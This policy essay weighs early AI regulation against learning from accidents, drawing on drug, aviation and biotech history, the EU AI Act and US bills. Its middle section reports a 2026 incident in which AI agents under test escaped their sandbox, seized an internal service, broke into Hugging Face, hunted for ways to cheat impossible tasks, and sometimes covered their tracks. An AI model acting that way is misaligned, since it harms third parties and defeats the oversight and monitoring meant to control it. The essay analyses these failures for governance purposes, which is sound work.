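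Having 95% confidence in a safety argument means there is a 5% chance that the argument does not adequately support its claim. This is not the same as a 5% chance of catastrophe, because the system might be safe anyway. But a society would want far less doubt than that about a claim that a model cannot cause a pandemic.

The precision of these numbers can mislead. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases had a negative view of calculating confidence, and one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models instead of human experts to estimate the probabilities. This would make the process easier to repeat, but repeating it would not reveal a mistake that all the models shared. The calculation seems more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding that a system has passed.

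### Whether a flawed approval is better than none

All three inquiries found serious faults in how organisations judged safety, but none recommended abolishing those judgments. The Department of Transportation OIG, which audited the 737 MAX certification, also recognised that the FAA had historically had an excellent safety record. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that significant events at US reactors had averaged almost zero a year for more than 25 years. The NRC is describing its own success, and better equipment and management probably account for some of the improvement. Still, the record shows that a badly flawed approval system can improve.

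A weak test can also be useful immediately. In the example at the start of this section, the test that caught only 20% of dangerous systems would reduce harm by a fifth if those systems were equally harmful and their use stayed the same. But by the break-even condition, a 25% rise in the use of approved systems would cancel that benefit.

As with other safeguards, the comparison depends on whether the system would be in use anyway. Airlines could not have carried passengers on the 737 MAX without certification, so the faulty approval made the crashes possible. Green warned of this kind of effect with human oversight. A poor compulsory test is more likely to help where companies can release a model without permission.

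### How approvals could be more reliable

Barrett and colleagues want safety cases to be challenged by people from outside the company whose explicit task is to find flaws. Being an outsider is not enough, as the QinetiQ case showed. A useful tester has to examine the evidence, run its own tests on the version the company will use, and be able to report bad news without losing the next contract. The company's own testers need protection too, because AI developers will always know more about their systems than outsiders do. The American ban on pressuring Boeing's certification staff would be a sensible model.

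Developers could also state how confident they are and which doubts remain. The list of doubts is more useful than a confidence figure. If the Nimrod safety case had shown on its first page that 40% of hazards remained open, the people approving it would have found it harder to assume that the work was finished. Regulators could require AI developers to disclose their confidence and remaining doubts, and to limit each claim to a stated use, so that a claim about a chatbot would not automatically cover the same model when it operates a company's computers.

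Approvals could expire after a set period, or sooner if the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or expands its use, or if somebody defeats its safeguards. The FAA has a similar rule for major design changes. Deciding which changes matter is difficult because developers update AI systems constantly. If every small update required a full review, testers would have less time for important changes, and reviews could become the kind of paperwork that the Kemeny Commission thought could make nuclear plants less safe.

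Monitoring can reveal what the original tests missed. Casper and Mindermann recommend real-world trials and gradual release, as with new medicines, to check for possible effects on users' mental health. Governments could also place inspectors inside AI companies, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. Two inspectors at each frontier developer would cost little because there are so few developers, but they would need access to internal models and enough expertise to understand what they saw.

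Someone also has to act on what monitoring finds. The engineer's memo preceded Three Mile Island by 13 months, a hot-air duct had burst in another Nimrod in 2004, and the FAA had its estimate of further crashes before the second 737 MAX crashed. An approval for an AI system could state which findings would lead to the approval being suspended and who would have the authority to suspend it, before customers and revenue depend on the system.

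## Whether early accidents teach enough to justify waiting

The 737 MAX crashes and the accident at Three Mile Island led to stricter regulation, and people who want to learn first and correct afterwards expect AI accidents to have the same effect. That will happen only if the accidents are small enough for society to survive, and if people notice them, trace them to a cause and fix it. Accidents of the same kind also need to happen fairly often, or nobody can tell whether the fix worked.

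If a type of accident happens at random once every 20 years on average, there is a 61% chance (e⁻⁰·⁵) that ten years will pass without one, even with no new rule to prevent it. A rule that halves the accident rate raises that chance only to 78% (e⁻⁰·²⁵), so ten years without an accident are weak evidence that the rule is working. For an accident that usually happens 20 times a year, the same rule should cut the number to about ten. Without the rule, the chance of a year with ten or fewer accidents would be only about 1%.

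People also learn less if they are bad at any one step. If they notice 80% of accidents, trace 80% of those to a cause and fix 80% of the causes, they learn from 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of all accidents. If they notice only 20%, they learn from 13%, and even perfect investigations and fixes would raise that only to 20%.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. A 1906 federal law banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs but did not require proof of safety. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs that worked against bacterial infections. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, Massengill's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and its laboratory approved the mixture's appearance, taste and fragrance.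 The company had distributed 240 gallons by September, and the first reports of deaths came from Tulsa, Oklahoma, in October.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority to punish a company for selling an unsafe drug. It could seize Massengill's Elixir Sulfanilamide only because the drug contained no alcohol, which a product called an "elixir" had to contain. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the drug, and they recovered more than 234 gallons. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the number of deaths at 105. The search may have saved as many as 4,000 lives.

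Few accidents are easier to learn from than this one, because patients fell ill within days of taking one product from one company, and a simple animal test would have shown that it was poisonous.

But by the 1930s people already widely regarded the 1906 law as obsolete, as Ballentine (1981) recalls in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. By 1937 the two sides had resolved most of their arguments about a replacement, yet Congress had stalled. The deaths got the bill moving and also changed its contents. The reforms officials had been seeking included food standards, factory inspections and a ban on false claims about medicines, according to the FDA's *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before selling it.

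### Thalidomide

The control Congress created in 1938 was weak. A company had to send the FDA its evidence that a drug was safe, and the agency had 60 days to object, or up to 180 if it extended the deadline. If the agency did nothing, the company could start selling the drug. Companies could also give doctors unapproved drugs for trials with hardly any supervision.

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA a month earlier. She thought the evidence of safety was poor and told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal*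 about nerve damage in people who had taken the drug for a long time. She then asked for more evidence, including evidence that it would not harm a fetus. The company complained to her superiors, but she had still not approved the drug in November 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to birth defects and Grünenthal withdrew it.

More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects, about 5,000 of them in West Germany. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, including some whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

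The thalidomide case is about as close as history comes to a test of an imperfect control. West Germany had about a million births a year, so over four years of sales the drug harmed roughly 1.25 children in every 1,000. The United States had more than four million births a year, so a single year at the German rate would have harmed about 5,000 American children. The actual number would probably have been lower because sales would have taken time to grow, but even a tenth of that figure, 500 children, would have been about 30 times the official American count.

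The gaps in the law did allow some harm. Richardson-Merrell had already sent about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 patients in what the company called trials. Its records were poor, so the true number of American victims may be higher than 17.

The success also depended heavily on Kelsey. A less stubborn reviewer would probably have approved the drug, and one case can't show how well the 1938 law worked on average. Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects when she first objected, but she delayed the drug for more than a year, and in that time the harm it caused in other countries revealed the danger. The United States could learn from their accident because it had not yet approved the drug. AI developers often release a model in many countries on the same day, so regulators in those countries can't first see whether it causes harm elsewhere.

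The harm from thalidomide appeared months after the dose, and in the child rather than the patient. It took four years to identify the drug as the cause, compared with a few weeks for Elixir Sulfanilamide.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to tighten the drug laws since 1959, mainly because of high prices, but his bill was in trouble until the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed the new law that October. Thalidomide had shown why automatic approval had to end and why trials needed tighter rules, but the law also required proof that new drugs worked, which had nothing to do with the accident, since nobody doubted that thalidomide helped people sleep. Legislators may go beyond the lessons of an accident, and Peltzman thought that in this case doing so had left patients worse off.

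### Commercial aviation

Commercial aviation offers the best evidence that an industry can learn from its accidents. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra calculated the number of passenger boardings per passenger death on commercial flights worldwide.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
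| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 97%, even though the last period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

Airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash. International rules require governments to investigate accidents to prevent more of them, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has been fully independent of the aviation regulator since 1975. It publishes its findings and recommends changes to airlines, manufacturers and the regulator.

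An accident in December 1974 shows how aviation safety improved. A TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilots and the controllers had understood an instruction differently. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The regulator soon ordered airlines to fit devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. In 1976 NASA started a confidential system for pilots and controllers to report mistakes, so that the whole industry could learn from them before they led to deaths.

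Better engines, flight simulators and weather forecasts also made flying safer, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from accident investigations. Aviation has also never relied on accidents alone to find safety problems, since regulators certify each type of aircraft before it carries passengers.

Aviation is unusually well suited to learning from accidents. A crash kills hundreds of people at most, and there were enough crashes in the early decades to reveal patterns. Airlines can't hide crashes, and investigators usually recover wreckage and recordings. A regulator can then ground every aircraft of the same type within days.

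### Recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists adopted precautions before they had an accident to learn from. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, and some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to suspend certain experiments.

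About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions suited to its estimated danger. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment and a ban on a few kinds of experiment.

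Researchers then tested the danger deliberately. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them, all under the strictest containment. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979 and within a few years had exempted most experiments. Nobody is known to have caught a disease from an organism made this way.

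Either the precautions prevented an accident or there was little danger to begin with. Later experiments suggest the danger was small, in which case the early rules delayed some useful research for little gain in safety. But the scientists could not have known that in 1975, and they found out without anybody getting hurt. Their example weakens the claim that people can learn about a new technology only by letting things go wrong.

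AI developers would find the example hard to copy. The NIH paid for much of the research, so it could threaten to withdraw grants from laboratories that ignored the guidelines, while the leading AI companies raise their own money. Biologists could also weaken their bacteria so that any that escaped would die.

### The 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

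OpenAI was measuring how well the models could find and exploit software weaknesses. To see their full abilities, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. It relied instead on an isolated environment, where agents (copies of a model that act on their own) were supposed to work separately and without free access to the internet. OpenAI reconstructed the events in a technical report.

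| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and staff found that they had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and made repairs |
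| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and made a public statement |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

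Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

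OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Many agents spent enormous effort looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar cheating during training, which may have made the agents more likely to try it.

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have helped. In later tests, its ordinary product settings reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the system in use before July would have worked, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using lessons from the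 incident.

### The repairs and the second pause

In late July, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks and locked away the research model. It isolated risky work more strictly and required monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning when tests or training involved tools. If a monitor raises a severe alert, staff must now pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also set clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can restart it, and began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible.

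These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI paused training again. Kahn concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that the August improvements had been insufficient.

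Still, detection had improved a great deal. In July OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked another company. In September its monitor took 15 minutes, and the failure came at the next step, acting on the alert.

KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with no internet access for its frontier models. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, announced that they had looked for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system and found several new ones, this time before an accident exposed them.

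### Accidents that nobody noticed

Many similar incidents preceded the July attack. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 cases in which agents from leading developers acted against their users' intentions, sometimes escaping from test environments or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

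OpenAI then searched its records for more incidents. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that by early October the company had notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face attack the worst case it had found. In another case, agents made at least 15,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*. Reuters reported the wiki edits in September.

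Small AI accidents therefore seem frequent enough to learn from, but companies have been slow to notice them. People notice a plane crash within hours, while OpenAI took months to find out what its own agents had done.

### The limits on the outside investigation

OpenAI invited three researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to examine the attack. They spent six days at the company over three visits and found it cooperative. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models.

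OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues would examine, from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the warnings in May and most of the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues agreed to answer seven questions about what the agents did and why. They were not to assess how well the safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. They could not run the research model, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they stated that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions.

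The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts to study, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The model had taken part in the incident, and it made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to catch. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers used about $400,000 worth of computing and warned that relying on the model might weaken their findings.

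Wijk and colleagues also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, a conflict that a government investigator would not have. This worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders but objected that the company chose who investigated it and what they saw. They quoted Greenblatt, who wrote that the team's understanding had "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when OpenAI provided much fuller data. If the researchers had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have published a less accurate account.

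METR wants developers to log all such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators would be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, which could take weeks or months. American air-crash investigators already have comparable powers and can act without the airline's invitation.

### What each position can claim

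People who want to learn from accidents before imposing controls can point out that this one was survivable and taught OpenAI a great deal. Regulators writing rules in 2025 probably would not have asked whether a test contained impossible tasks, or whether agents would start to cooperate without permission. The attack also prompted action beyond OpenAI. More than 100 companies signed an open letter about AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), and the summer's incidents have since been used to argue for new laws. However, 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that the letter contains no binding commitments.

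Supporters of early controls can reply that OpenAI had its lesson in late May and did not act on it. The on-call staff had another chance to act two weeks before the break-in. A rule requiring developers to stop a test after unauthorised internet access, and to get an outsider's approval before restarting it, might have prevented the attack. Writing that rule would not have required predicting how the agents would behave.

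But an early rule would have helped only if it covered internal use. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the EU's incident-reporting rules may not apply to the research model that did most of the damage. A licence required only for public release would not have applied to that model either.

The incident also supports concerns about false confidence. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and trusted it enough to run powerful models with fewer of its other safeguards. Many of the agents' separate environments depended on the same internal service, which made a common-cause failure possible. After the repairs of early July, the company restarted the tests within a day, and agents were back on the internet a day later. It is less clear whether the isolation made things worse overall, because without it OpenAI might have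 cancelled the tests or run them with even less protection. Cancelling them would have deprived the company of results it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

The accident stayed small partly because of luck. The agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI would score their test, and they stopped making progress there after Hugging Face cut off their access. OpenAI did not yet know they had left its network. If that information had been on a hospital's computers, the first well-documented accident of this kind might have killed people.

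## Whether early rules can be corrected later

The attack on Hugging Face gave American legislators a reason to act, and by December 2026 several had written bills. Some rules for a technology this new will be wrong, so the value of acting early depends partly on how quickly a government can correct them.

One worry is that an early rule won't be corrected, because companies build their compliance departments around it, consultants make a living from it, and legislators move on to other subjects. The opposite worry is that a government will weaken a good rule as soon as it begins to bind, because that is when companies start to feel the cost.

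Suppose a good rule is worth 10 a year and a mistaken one costs 10 a year. A government that legislates now has a 60% chance of getting it right, and one that waits two years is certain to. Over ten years, waiting is worth 8 × 10 = 80. If the government acts now and needs T years to replace a mistaken rule with a good one, acting is worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (10 × (10 − T) − 10 × T) = 100 − 8T

Acting now is therefore better if the government can correct a mistake within two and a half years. If it never corrects the mistake, acting now is worth only 20.

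The calculation assumes that good rules stay in place. But a procedure that lets officials repair a bad rule in a few months also lets a lobby remove a good one just as quickly, so a government can't eliminate one risk without increasing the other.

### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, with duties set to begin in stages. The EU later changed that timetable through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* traces the change to a proposal the European Commission published on 19 November 2025.

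| Duty | First date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, for example on social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
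| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay had practical causes. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the technical standards, compliance-checking systems and Commission guidelines were all unfinished. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, adds that some countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the law. Companies trying to comply in August 2026 would therefore have had trouble finding out how to do so.

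The EU's amendment of its AI law is some evidence that early rules can be changed. The National Law Review calls it the law's first substantive amendment, and it came within two years. It loosened some rules but also added a ban on sexual images. But eight months passed between the proposal and the change, which is a long time in AI. The EU published the final text on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk duties were due to begin, which Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes as "at the very last minute". Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to, while companies that had done nothing got another 16 months. Both may be less inclined to prepare on time for the next deadline.

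The amendment mostly changed when the high-risk duties begin. It did little to test whether the EU chose the right uses to classify as high-risk. Nobody has yet had to comply with the duties, so there is no experience of compliance to guide a correction.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Many laws use the computing power that went into training a model to decide whether the law covers it. For a model of the standard design, a developer can estimate this in advance:

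training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ and be subject to the stricter duties, though the two models might be equally dangerous.

A fixed threshold for training computing power goes out of date. More models cross it as computers become cheaper, including ordinary ones that raise no concern, and dangerous models can fall below it as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the computing power. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on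 much of the large model's ability with little computing power. These thresholds also ignore the computing power that models now use when they answer.

Legislators have tried several ways to fix compute thresholds. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment. SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold but counts later training along with the first run, and it applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

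The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has also published a case for regulating companies instead of models, because criteria based on computing power may quickly become obsolete. A company that spends billions on AI research is likely to have dangerous models however it trains them. SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, combines spending and computing criteria. It would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Developers would find it harder to escape these rules by training more efficiently, but the rules would miss a small company with a specialised biological model, which was Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

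How easily a threshold can be corrected depends partly on who can change it. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law, and can also apply the rules to a model that falls below it. In California, a state department must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes for the legislature to enact.

### California's second attempt

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out principles that legislators could use, including "trust but verify", without supporting or opposing any bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then rewrote SB 53 around openness. The Carnegie Endowment reported at the time that SB 53 left out some of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, such as liability for developers.

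Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on how California should implement SB 53, gives the fullest account of the law's purpose. The law relies on AI companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. The law is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by producing information that later laws can use.

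The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, reached a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), where John Bailey calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. So supporters and sceptics of regulation can both accept compulsory transparency laws, for different reasons.

But a law that mainly gathers information can also entrench some mistakes. Singer and colleagues warn that California's first choices, including which companies to cover, how much detail to demand in their safety frameworks, and how to sort incident reports, will shape its policy for years. They also think that the state needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents, and that it has yet to respond to the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Expertise is scarce enough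 that people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI, and the state office that receives the incident reports.

New York and Illinois have followed California with changes, so states can evidently correct each other's laws as well as their own, making them weaker or stronger. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed certain risks. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the version that became law dropped the ban and copied much of SB 53, so New York weakened its rule before it had applied to anyone. Illinois went further than California, enacting the first requirement for a yearly outside audit, according to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*.

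California legislators introduced new AI bills on 7 December 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) examines two of that day's bills. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, bringing it closer to what he thinks it should have been from the start. SB 27 would limit how much of its computing power a large developer could use for AI research, and would require it to wait before using a new model for that research. The government could adjust these limits over time.

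Mowshowitz supports both bills. A year earlier, he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 because he would have worried that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. Lifland and colleagues also support both bills and have advised one of SB 27's sponsors.

The bills are a good sign for people who hope to start with a light rule and strengthen it later, but they may not become law. SB 1047 reached the governor's desk and was vetoed. It is also hard to credit SB 53 for the new bills. Mowshowitz attributes the change in what legislators will consider to events, and most of the events that alarmed people in 2026 became public through companies, journalists and victims, because SB 53's incident reports are confidential.

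### US federal practice in 2026

The federal government changed course faster than any state, and did so without a new law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) places the turning point in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, the Trump administration had spent months dismissing such risks and trying to override state safety laws.

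In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

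OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6. It had planned a general launch, but at the government's request began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also thinks this amounts to government approval of new models.

This was a quick way to correct mistakes. The order against Anthropic lasted 19 days, whereas the EU needed eight months to move a date. But the government published no standard for models to meet, so companies could not prepare for the test and outsiders could not suggest a better one. A decision about public release also may not cover internal use. In the same week that GPT-5.6 was approved, copies of the model running in an internal test with some safeguards off helped to break into Hugging Face.

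Whether discretion is used well depends on who exercises it. The Commerce Department's testing centre is formally independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. A centre in that position could approve a dangerous model to please the president, or block a safe one made by a company the president dislikes, and outsiders could not easily detect either mistake.

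In September six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House that made four commitments but set no dates. On 3 December they agreed to deadlines. Each company will form an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also announce a plan for technical controls by that date and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January as well.

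Four weeks is very fast, but the pledges remain voluntary. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

### Four proposals for a federal law

Congress had passed none of the four main proposals by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the fourth, a confidential draft that Anthropic circulated to legislators.

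| Proposal | Condition for deployment | Who tests | When the government can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Model meets government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | When the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Government approves the release | Independent organisations | By withholding approval, or if the model is dangerous |
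| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standard | Independent organisations | If the model is dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | No general approval | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address internal use, because its evaluators would test models before companies deployed them internally and again before release. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three congressional bills.

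The bill's weakness is its start date. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other duties would begin only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028. The delay would give the government time to write standards and hire evaluators, and the EU's experience shows the risk of starting a duty before the standards exist. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set shorter deadlines. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it gave a new official 180 days to make each of three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for company safety frameworks and a licensing system for the independent testers.

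Anthropic's draft relies most on waiting for clear danger. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, and an evaluator who found it imminent would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. Anthropic calls these "sensible policies". Hashim (2026) replies in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

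The main difficulty is the word "imminent". A model with a 2% chance of enabling a pandemic within the next five years poses an enormous expected harm, but a court might well decide that the harm is not imminent. By the time it was, someone might already have the information needed to cause a pandemic. This narrow test protects companies from a regulator who blocks models on a hunch, but it excludes the risks that best justify early control.

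Hashim also fears that passing a weak law would end the debate and prevent a stronger one. The recent history of the bills is a little more encouraging. A draft called the Great American AI Act would have stopped states from regulating frontier AI for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed seven weeks later, would have overridden the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But none of the three congressional bills pending in December would override a stronger state law.

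Smaller errors were also corrected. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft did not count a model deceiving its developer to evade controls as a critical safety incident, although the state laws did. The FRONTIER Act included it in July. But a draft is easy to correct because nobody relies on it yet.

### If-then commitments

If-then commitments tie a safeguard to a model's abilities instead of a date. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. If a developer has such a model, it must be able to stop users from getting that help and terrorists from stealing the weights. If it can't, it must delay deployment, or even development, until it can.

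An if-then commitment avoids one kind of mistake because it costs little if the danger never comes. It also corrects itself for timing, which a date in a statute cannot do. But the developer has to notice the ability early enough to prepare:

warning level = danger level − (monthly growth in ability × months needed to build the safeguard)

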